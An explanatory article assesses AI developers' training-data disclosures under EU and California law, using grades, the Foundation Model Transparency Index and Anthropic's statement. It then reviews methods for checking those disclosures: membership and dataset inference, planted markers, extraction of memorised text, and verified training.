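| Score | Dimension | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Clarity | Unambiguous wording that is easy to understand |
| Transparency | Completeness | All the relevant and necessary information |
| Transparency | Consistency | The same terms, format and structure throughout |
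| Transparency | Correctness | Accurate and reliable information |
| Usefulness | Accessibility | A document that is easy to obtain and navigate |
| Usefulness | Comprehension | Information that the intended readers can interpret |

The evaluator gives each metric a mark of 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient). Important metrics have larger weights, so a missing data source costs more than a missing optional remark. Expressed as a share of the points available, the score is

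Σ (weight × mark) ÷ Σ weight.

Blankvoort and colleagues score each dimension in each section of the template by taking a weighted average of the marks for its metrics. For example, if three metrics have weights of 3, 1 and 1 and get marks of 1, 0.5 and 0, the score is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 70%. They average the dimension scores into section scores, then combine these into two totals with letter grades from A+ to F.

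They count optional fields as compulsory, to reward companies that volunteer more information. They exclude fields that don't apply. For instance, a developer that used no synthetic data loses nothing by leaving the follow-up questions about it blank.

The researchers set the weights using their own judgement. One researcher scored each document and another reviewed the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. Because the second researcher had already seen the first one's scores, this agreement is weak evidence that another team would give the same scores.

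### The first five documents

In January 2026, five months after the duty took effect for new models, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They found four from other developers, and a Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but was not labelled a public summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
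|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% | 97.14% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.02% | 71.11% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% | 94.74% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.50% | 86.01% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% | 24.54% |

The Apertus team filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply. Microsoft left out whole sections, including the one on users' data. In response to the template's question about data collected from the web, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. SpeakLeash lost points because it sent readers to separate papers for details of its public datasets.

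Phi-4 scores so far below the other four that it would rank last under any reasonable weighting. The order of the other four is less certain. The published usefulness totals put SmolLM3 15 points ahead of Bielik, but a plain average of the section scores in the same table puts Bielik ahead, 83.5% to 69.8%. The totals must either use some further weighting or contain an error.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces what OpenAI, Google and Mistral said about training data in the technical documentation for new models. OpenAI described GPT-5's data in one sentence, which listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Google's and Mistral's descriptions were slightly longer but no more specific.

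Open Future, a European think tank, suggested two reasons why the companies had not published proper summaries. They may have been waiting for someone else to go first, since the AI Office could not yet enforce the duty. They may also have been reluctant to show that they all use much the same data, which is everything they can get from the public web. If they do use the same data, their lists of the largest web domains would be nearly identical and would reveal no valuable secrets. This prediction is testable, but it conflicts with xAI's claim in court that its choice of sources gives it an advantage.

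Google and OpenAI gave a different reason. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, they told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the law required, while Mistral did not respond. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a later commentary by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), argues in response that if small teams could complete the template, well-funded companies could too. This is a good answer to the complaint that the form is too difficult, but it is less convincing about the risks of disclosure. A team that has already published its datasets reveals nothing new by listing them, while a company facing copyright claims might reveal a great deal.

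### After enforcement began

On August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and 20 models that appeared to need one but had none. Blankvoort and Pandit belong to the lab, which is based in Dublin. By December 2, its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones.

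All six companies that had published nothing in January now have at least one summary on the tracker. The timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered more than the duty itself, which had already applied for a year.

The totals are a rough guide to compliance. Of the 80 summaries, 16 have not yet been graded, and 12 of those are from Microsoft. Some of the 12 cover old models such as Phi-1, whose summaries are not due until August 2027, so part of the growth since August comes from one company's older models.

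The number of missing summaries depends on how one counts models. Google accounts for 14 of the 46, but it publishes documents that cover a whole family of models and may believe that some of the 14 don't need their own summary. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that Sol would not need a separate summary if OpenAI had built it from Luna without significant changes, but the lab intends to treat such models as separate.

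The figure of 46 may also be too low. In August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have published summaries since then. But Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi, which the lab named among the Chinese companies that had recently released models, appear in neither of the tracker's lists.

The tracker's grades show a wide gap between open projects and the leading commercial models.

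| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM France | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
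| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Of the 64 graded summaries, only 3 got below a C for transparency, but 27 got below a C for usefulness. Many companies evidently fill in the form without giving readers much they can act on. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

Some commercial developers have done better. NVIDIA got a B for transparency on its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, and Adobe got a B+ for usefulness on its Firefly image generator. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good summary. Phi-4's weights are public, but it has the lowest grades on the tracker.

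### What the summaries leave out

Many of the summaries that the lab read in August had the same faults:

- **No crawl version.** Most providers said that they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but not which version. Each version contains the pages collected in a certain period, so a publisher who knew the version could search it for her own pages.
- **No domains.** The template asks for the largest web domains, but the lab found no provider that had named the websites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly taking users' comments to train Claude, and Anthropic's summary gave no information about domains that would help anyone to judge the claim.
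- **No crawler name.** Some companies, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers. A website owner needs the name to block a crawler or to recognise its visits in her records.
- **Conditional wording.** Microsoft said that it "may" use a certain method to filter out illegal content, which does not tell a reader whether it used the method for the model in question.
- **Gaps on known problems.** The lab found no mention of the data sources that are the subject of current lawsuits. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

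The lab also had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Some summaries the lab counts as missing may therefore exist on pages it has not found.

Trade secrecy explains some of these omissions better than others. A list of domains is close to what xAI wants to protect in its case against California. But Common Crawl is free to everyone, and a rival would probably gain little from learning which version a company used. The name of a crawler is even less of a secret, since crawlers that follow convention send their name to every site they visit.

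Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in facts that a summary would not reveal.

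Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports, citing Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. She said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request will get a second one, and can then be fined for not replying. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

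These requests first target companies that published nothing or did not reply. The lab's grades cannot show whether a vague summary also breaks the law, because only the AI Office and the courts can decide what counts as "sufficiently detailed".

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators that its disclosures satisfy. Only 20 of the indicators are about data. They are among the 34 that concern how the company built its main model. Another 30 concern the model itself, and the other 36 concern how people use it.

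The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people then scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. That agreement rate is better evidence of reliability than the Dublin group has for its grades. Companies could dispute their scores, and the discussions that followed raised the average by nearly 10 points.

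IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 40. Companies did particularly badly on two groups of data indicators. The 12 data acquisition indicators cover how a company obtained its data, such as which datasets it licensed and what it paid. The 5 data properties indicators cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the company describes it well enough for someone to reproduce it.

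| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

AI21 Labs shows why the two groups need separate scores. It disclosed nearly everything about where its data came from but none of the information the index covers about what the data contained. Even IBM's full marks do not mean full disclosure, because several of the acquisition indicators require only the five largest sources of a given type. A novelist whose book was in the sixth largest source would not learn this from an answer that earned full marks.

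Copyright lawsuits discourage all these companies from disclosing their data, yet their scores range from 0% to 100%. The index concludes that much depends on each company's choices. Customers may also matter, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information before they buy.

The fall from the 2024 average of 58 is hard to interpret, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. They also made several stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

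The change in companies also affects the average, though it cannot explain the whole fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, compares the nine companies in both editions. Seven scored lower, including Mistral (down 37 points), Meta (down 29) and OpenAI (down 14), while IBM and Writer improved.

Part of Mistral's drop may reflect its refusal to take part in 2025, which left the researchers to rely on what they could find. In 2024, it wrote its own report, and companies that did so often revealed things they had never published before. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

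Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025. So the evidence supports some decline in openness, but not an 18-point decline on a constant scale.

The index is annual, and Orr still cited the December 2025 edition in October 2026. That edition's scores are for models current in May 2025, before either disclosure law took effect, so they cannot show how companies responded to those laws. The tracker provides some evidence of their responses. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on the index's data acquisition indicators, and all three have since published an EU summary, though none of those graded so far has received higher than a C+.

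The tracker and the index can also give opposite impressions of the same company. IBM has the best score in the index's history, but the tracker lists four of its Granite models as lacking a public summary and none as having one. The tracker also lists Palmyra X5, the model that earned Writer its high index score, as lacking one. A company can disclose a lot about its data in its own format and still not publish the summary that EU law requires.

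*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* makes the broader criticism that, although an index is good for comparing companies, it is often unclear what each point is supposed to achieve, such as protecting privacy or copyright. Every point also counts equally toward the total, so a company can gain as much by publishing its organisation chart as by naming the publishers that licensed data to it, although only the publishers' names would help an author.

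### One question under the California law

The first topic in AB 2013 is the sources or owners of the datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered with broad categories in their statements under the law. Orr reports that OpenAI listed public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, data labelled by people, and users' data. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* summarises Anthropic's answer as the internet and data that other companies sell.

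Johnston considers xAI's statement about as vague as the other two. Google gave similar information in a different document, the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, users' data, synthetic data, and data from Google's own business and staff. These descriptions would fit almost any large language model, so they do little to help people choose between the companies' products, which California says is one of the law's purposes.

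Johnston judges Anthropic's statement to be the longest and in many ways the most detailed of the three AB 2013 statements, and still finds serious gaps in it:

- On the number of data points, Anthropic refers to "billions of tokens". Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. If Anthropic used a similar amount, "billions" would suggest a figure between about 15 and 15,000 times too small.
- On when it collected its public data, Anthropic refers readers to the documentation of each model. Johnston looked in the document for Claude Opus 4.7 and found no such dates.
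- On aggregate consumer information, it says that the data may include this to the extent that its sources contain it. That would be true of any dataset.
- On copyright, it says that the data "may include" protected material, and does not mention the pirated books behind its copyright settlement.

Anthropic also bought and scanned large numbers of printed books. Johnston argues that the company's statement omits these books unless they count as data from a third party. This may be an omission, but it is hard to prove because the category of third-party data is so broad, and such vague wording helps a company avoid making false statements.

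Johnston suspected that Anthropic had used AI to write the statement, and a detection program classified it as AI-written. AI-written text can still be accurate. A more revealing experiment was to give Claude the text of the law and ask it to write a vague statement for an imaginary company that followed normal industry practice. Some of the results contained nearly the same phrases as Anthropic's statement. If a program can write most of a company's disclosure without information about its records, the disclosure reveals little about them. However, the experiment was informal, and a recent version of Claude might have been trained on the real statement.

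### High grades for short answers

Bria's summary shows that a document can get high marks while disclosing little. Bria states that it trained its image generator only on licensed data, so most of the template's questions do not apply. The summary got full marks for transparency in six of the eight sections, including those on web data, users' data and synthetic data.

A company can score higher while disclosing less, because its score is the percentage of applicable metrics it satisfies. Suppose one company uses many kinds of data, so 120 equally weighted metrics apply to it, and it satisfies 90. It scores 75%. A second company says that all its data is licensed, so only 40 metrics apply, and it satisfies 36. The second company scores 90%, although it has provided less than half as much information.

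This is fair if the second company's statement is true, because it has less to report. But the score would be the same if the statement were false. A company that had crawled millions of websites could raise its grade by denying it, because admitting it would bring more questions on which it could lose points.

Correctness is one of the six dimensions, and an evaluator can penalise an answer that contradicts itself or conflicts with well-known facts. But the evaluators worked from the published documents and did not compare them with the files the developers had used. The index has the same limitation, since it scores what companies disclose without inspecting their data. An A from the Dublin group is therefore good evidence that a summary is clear and follows the template, but almost no evidence about whether the developer left out a source. Finding a false or missing entry requires other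 methods, such as tests on the model or access to the data.

A low grade means that readers cannot learn much from a document. It is not evidence that the developer used pirated books or private messages, because an honest company with a cautious legal department could get the same D+ as a company concealing such data.

### Contents without reasons

Orr doubts that better summaries would make companies accountable even if every entry were true and complete. Developers build datasets through a long series of improvised decisions, each affecting later ones. Documentation written afterwards presents the process as a neat sequence of steps. Readers do not see which alternatives the developers rejected or why, so they have no clear decision to challenge.

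Orr, for example, cites research suggesting that the way web crawlers choose pages can favour older, well-connected sites run by English-speaking institutions. A complete list of domains would show that a dataset leaned towards such sites, but not whether the developer had wanted this, had noticed it and decided that correcting it would cost too much, or had never changed a default setting. Someone who objected would need a different argument in each case.

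How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer copied her book does not need to know why, and an accurate list of works would be enough for her to begin a claim. Orr's argument is stronger when the concern is bias. If a medical chatbot was trained mostly on studies of men, the remedy depends on whether its developer filtered out other studies or could not find any.

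AB 2013 requires developers to give some reasons, such as why they cleaned or modified their data. But a company can answer that it did so to improve quality, which no one can dispute or use. Requiring longer explanations might only produce longer versions of the same answer. Published reasons are also harder to check than published contents, because a company can describe its motives however it likes afterwards, whereas a file either contains a document or does not. Records made at the time, such as a developer's dated instructions to the people who filtered its data, would be more reliable evidence of its reasons.

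## Tests of whether a training-data disclosure is true

Suppose a developer's summary of its training data lists news sites, Wikipedia and a licensed archive of journals. The summary could be false because the developer didn't use the journals, or because it also used a pirated library and left it out. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes the first as a question of precision (did the developer use what it disclosed?) and the second as a question of recall (did it disclose everything it used?).

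Recall is much harder to check than precision. To test precision, a checker can take articles from the journal archive and look for signs that the model trained on them. To test recall, she first has to guess what might be missing from the disclosure. She could test for a well-known pirated library, because lists of its books exist, but she would be unlikely to think of a collection bought from a company she had never heard of. Even if she finds no sign of the sources she tests for, the disclosure may still omit others. High grades for published summaries don't show that the summaries are complete, since the graders did not see the data.

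### Membership inference

Models tend to do better on examples they trained on than on new ones. Membership inference uses this difference to test whether a given item was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on classifiers trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and on data that included hospital discharge records. For a page of a novel and a language model, a simple version has four steps:

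1. Run the page through the model and compute its loss, L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token), where N is the number of tokens and p(token) is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it.
2. Compute the loss for similar texts that the model has certainly never seen.
3. Choose a threshold that few of the unseen texts fall below.
4. If the page's loss is below the threshold, conclude that the model trained on it.

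The false-positive rate is the share of unseen texts that the test flags as training data, and the true-positive rate is the share of training texts that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both.

A page full of clichés has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it. Some tests therefore divide the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program. Others subtract a second model's loss on the same text.

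How much a positive result means depends on how likely it was beforehand that the developer had used the text. If that probability is q, then after a positive result it becomes

q × TPR ÷ [q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Take a test with 5% true positives and 1% false positives. If the novelist thought it equally likely that the developer had or had not used her page, a positive result raises the probability to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01) = 83%. If she had put it at 10%, the result raises it only to 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.009) = 36%. A negative result tells her almost nothing. Starting from 50%, it lowers the probability to 49%, because the test misses 95% of training texts.

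### Old texts and new texts

Early tests on language models looked much better than they were because of how researchers chose the texts. The WikiMIA test set takes its training examples from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its unseen examples from pages from 2023 onwards. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated the two groups without running any language model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, looking for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the training examples, and a classifier based on which words appeared identified 94.7%. The best published test, which did use the language model, had identified 43.2%. Blind methods beat the published results on all eight test sets in the paper.

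In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found the same flaw with a different experiment. They replaced the older Wikipedia pages with other old pages that, like the newer ones, the models had not seen. The test still ranked the old pages above the newer ones, with an AUROC of 0.7 (guessing scores 0.5), because it was detecting the age of the text.

Tests of whether a text was in the training data lose most of their apparent success when researchers compare texts from the same source and period. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, using training and held-out text from a public collection called the Pile. No test reached an AUROC above 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub. One reason was that the models were trained for about one pass over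 a huge amount of text, so a single text left little trace. Another was that held-out text overlapped with the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in a held-out Wikipedia article also appeared in the training data.

The overlap also makes it unclear what counts as having used a text. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words of a training text, the tests confidently classified the result as unseen, though a copyright holder would probably consider it a copy. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had found the opposite error in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. Tests flagged unseen items as training data when they merely resembled a training example. Rezaei and Liu pointed out that a company could discredit an auditor in court by showing the judge how often this happens.

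### Stronger tests

The tests that Duan and colleagues tried used fairly little compute, so one that used more might have worked. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. It involves training many models similar to the suspect one, some with the text in question and some without, and checking which group the suspect model's loss on that text fits better. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of these reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters each.

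Under typical training conditions, the AUROC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was only 0.553. Repetition made detection easier. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744. A novelist could not use this method on a commercial chatbot because she would have to train many comparable models on similar data.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues found much the same overall result for larger models in the newest benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026). They tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and matched the training and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. Two methods tied for the best AUROC, 0.68, including the zlib ratio, which is one of the oldest and simplest.

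Results varied widely by type of data. For the eight more effective methods, the AUROC averaged 0.86 on problems from purpose-built maths datasets and 0.59 on everything else. Several methods were close to perfect on one set of school maths problems with the largest model, but they did no better than guessing on academic papers. These methods therefore have a real chance of catching a company that trained on a popular maths test, but probably not one that trained on a particular web page.

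Shi and colleagues also repeated the tests without matching the texts. One method's AUROC rose by 0.42 and another's fell by 0.31, so a poor choice of comparison texts can make a test look either better or worse than it is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, make the comparison fair by using a copy of the model saved partway through training. The training text used just before that point and the text used just after it come from the same source, but the saved copy was trained only on the earlier text. This works for open models released with their training data and saved copies, but the disclosures of those models need such a test least.

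### The false-positive rate that nobody can measure

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that even a much better test could not prove that a commercial model had trained on a given text. The novelist needs to know how often a chatbot trained without her book would still find it this familiar:

FPR = Pr(the test flags her book | the developer trained without it).

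To measure this, she would have to retrain the chatbot without her book, probably many times. She cannot, because she doesn't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and she could not afford the retraining even if she did. Researchers instead measure how often the test flags other texts that the existing chatbot was not trained on. But her book might be unusually easy to predict for reasons that do not apply to those texts.

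Zhang and colleagues show why unpublished drafts can also fail as a comparison, though they seem better. If J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, she might equally well have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every passage of the Harry Potter books from its data, the real text would still score as more familiar than a version about Leo Osborne, because the model was also trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. For a fair comparison, someone would have to rewrite all of those as well and train the model again. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that it was trained on the book.

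This argument defeats any claim that membership inference can prove, with a known error rate, that a model was trained on particular data. It matters less when membership inference is used only to find leads, because a suspiciously low loss might still justify questioning the company. But nobody can say how strong such evidence is, and a judge would have good reason to give it little weight. Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions: random markers planted in advance, watermarked text, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

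### Planted markers

Suppose a publisher prepares 1,000 random strings of characters, draws one by lot and hides it in the code of a web page. It keeps the other 999 secret. Later, it computes a model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never trained on the marker, the marker is no more likely than any other string to come near the top of the list. The chance that it ranks among the k lowest losses is therefore at most

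k ÷ 1,000,

or 1% for the top 10. The publisher does not need to retrain the model or know anything about how the company trained it. The calculation does require the draw to be truly random, and the marker must not influence anything else in the training data. A meaningless string that no human reader sees is unlikely to.

A watermark spreads the marker through the text. The software generating the text secretly sorts its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on this text picks up a slight preference for green words, which a statistical test can detect. According to Zhang and colleagues, the test can work when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark. Because software has to choose the words, the method is of little use to most novelists, but it suits an AI company that wants to know whether a rival trained on its chatbot's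 answers.

Unlike most other tests, markers help with recall. If thousands of publishers each planted one and checked it, they might discover an undisclosed source that no investigator had thought of. But a marker works only if it was in place before the developer collected the text, so it can't help with books already in a dataset. Developers also clean their data, and a filter that removes odd strings would remove the marker while keeping the article. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* lists making markers survive cleaning as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, failing to find a marker is poor evidence that the developer left the text out.

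### Many texts at once

An author usually suspects that a company used a whole body of work, which is easier to test than a single page. Dataset inference does this by combining weak evidence from many texts. In the version by Maini and colleagues, the author supplies passages the company might have used and similar passages she never published. An independent arbiter computes several membership scores for each passage. The arbiter uses half of the passages to learn which scores distinguish the two groups, then applies a statistical test to the other half.

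Averaging scores over many passages can reveal a small difference between training passages and unseen ones. Suppose the average scores of the two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. For single passages, that gives an AUROC of about 0.53, hardly better than guessing. With 1,000 passages in each group, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2 ÷ 1,000) = 0.045 standard deviations. The difference is 0.1 ÷ 0.045 = 2.2 standard errors, which would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

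In experiments using about 1,000 passages, the method detected training on every part of the Pile. It raised no false alarms when the model had trained on neither group of passages. Maini and colleagues counted a result as positive at p < 0.1, which would allow a false alarm in one test out of ten.

Averaging also magnifies every other difference between the groups. If the author's unpublished passages are a tenth of a standard deviation harder to predict because they cover different subjects, the calculation above gives the same result for a company that never trained on her work. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found this problem with blog posts, where small differences in topic were enough to produce false accusations against developers. The paper proposes replacing the unpublished passages with artificial ones that a language model writes in the style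 of the originals.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods, including these two, under more realistic conditions. It applied them to 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters to determine whether each had trained on certain sets of test questions or other specialised data. Only 201 of 335 results were correct.

On parts of the Pile, where the comparison text was suitable, the original method was right 28 times out of 32. But it also wrongly indicated that three OLMo 2 models had been trained on sections of two question sets, probably because those sections differed in style or difficulty from the ones used for comparison. The version with artificial text was right only 12 times out of 32 when it had 2,000 documents to imitate, and 23 times when it had far more text. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot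 yet replace open records of where data came from. A novelist would have particular trouble using either version, since she may have neither 1,000 unpublished passages in the same style nor enough text for a convincing imitation.

Most of these methods need the probability that the model assigns to each token, which the companies behind commercial chatbots might not reveal. Two papers try to avoid needing these probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model and measures how much its completions change, because the change is larger for texts that were in its training data. The method still needs comparison texts that were certainly not in the training data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also uses the model's replies, but its method fails if the developer used less than half of the suspect dataset.

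### Passages a model can recite

If a model can continue a book word for word at length, it almost certainly learned those words from a copy or a quotation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for this ability on 200 books. They moved through each book in steps of 10 characters. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. For comparison, a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage with a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

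The results varied widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Cooper and colleagues could get it to produce nearly all of the Harry Potter book from its opening words. Yet across Books3, the collection of pirated books from which they took their sample, the model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages. The next table shows how much of two books lies in passages that each model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books.

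| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Extracting a work's text from a model can expose a false denial that the model trained on it, but a failed attempt does not confirm that a denial is true. Meta's model had trained on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued the company, but someone who tried to extract it would have found almost nothing. Extraction also succeeds more often with famous works, perhaps because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web.

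To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on Llama models with four books published after those models were trained, and on Microsoft's Phi-4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages that passed the threshold were copyright notices, famous quotations and similar text that appears in many places. The full set of more than 3,000 experiments took the equivalent of 394 days on a single graphics processor, which a research group can afford but most authors cannot. The experiments also required access to the models' token probabilities.

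These checks make extraction the most convincing test available to an outsider. It shows that the model learned the words, but not which source they came from. Phi-4 had never trained on one of the copyrighted books, yet it could recite a King James Bible passage quoted in that book. Similarly, a developer could truthfully say that it did not use Books3 even if its model recites Harry Potter, because the model could have learned the text from copies on ordinary websites.

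A model may even complete a text that its training data does not contain. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* cites work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which language models pieced together a text word for word from fragments, although none of its word sequences of a given length appeared in the training data. A dishonest developer could therefore evade both disclosure and inspection by training on altered pieces of a book, so that a search for the book's sentences finds nothing. A recited paragraph might also make it look as if an honest developer had used a document it had excluded.

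### Checking with the developer's help

A developer that wants people to believe its summary can offer better evidence than any outsider could collect. The simplest way is to let someone repeat all or part of the training. A training log alone is not enough, because the developer might forge it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "proof of training data" for a protocol that checks a developer's account of the data used to train a model. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. It also commits in advance to the random choices used in training, so that it cannot pick convenient ones afterwards. The verifier reruns selected segments of training and compares the results with the saved copies. The other segments can be checked with less computation, because a model briefly performs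 better on data it has just been trained on. Each saved copy should therefore have an unusually low loss on the data reportedly used immediately before it was saved. The largest models in the paper's experiments had about 1 billion parameters. Rerunning a few segments takes a fraction of the computation used in the original training, but a small amount of undisclosed data could escape both checks.

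A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier check the training without seeing the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the dataset that would change if even one character of the data changed. The developer then proves mathematically that every training step used only the committed data. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes per step to produce such a proof for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the classifier was hundreds of times smaller than even a modest chatbot.

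Secure hardware could be more practical. Some chips have an enclave, a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read, and can sign a statement of which program ran there. A developer could train a model inside enclaves and publish the signed statement with a commitment to the data. It would have to do this from the start, since the statement would not cover training done elsewhere. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* still lists training modern models this way as a subject for research.

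Courts can order an inspection without any of this preparation. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US court allowed authors to inspect OpenAI's training data. Inspection requires no new technology and works at commercial scale, as long as the company has kept the files. The main burdens are experts' time and protecting secrets.

| Method | What success would establish | What the checker still has to trust |
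|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of the training | The logged data produced the repeated segments, and probably the rest | That the segments she did not repeat contain nothing extra |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model came from the committed data and nothing else | That the summary describes the committed data correctly |
| Secure hardware | A known program trained the model on the sealed data | The chip's maker, its security, and the summary's description of the data |
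| Inspection | The files contain, or do not contain, what the inspector searched for | That the company produced all the files it trained on |

The zero-knowledge proof and the secure hardware could solve much of the recall problem. If the proof covers the entire run from random starting parameters, the developer could not have used other data without changing the result, so the checker does not have to guess what might be missing. Two gaps would remain. If the developer started from another company's model, the proof would cover only the later training. The developer might also have trained on text that another model wrote after learning from the pirated library.

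Someone must also compare the committed data with the public summary, because a developer could commit to a dataset full of pirated books and still produce a valid proof. Commitments help little with this comparison because they depend on exact characters. The code for a novelist's own file would not match the code for a copy with different line breaks.

An inspector can compare the disclosure with the training data directly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* warns that a non-technical inspector might search only for exact phrases. Such a search would miss reworded copies. Searching also works only for sources the inspector already suspects.

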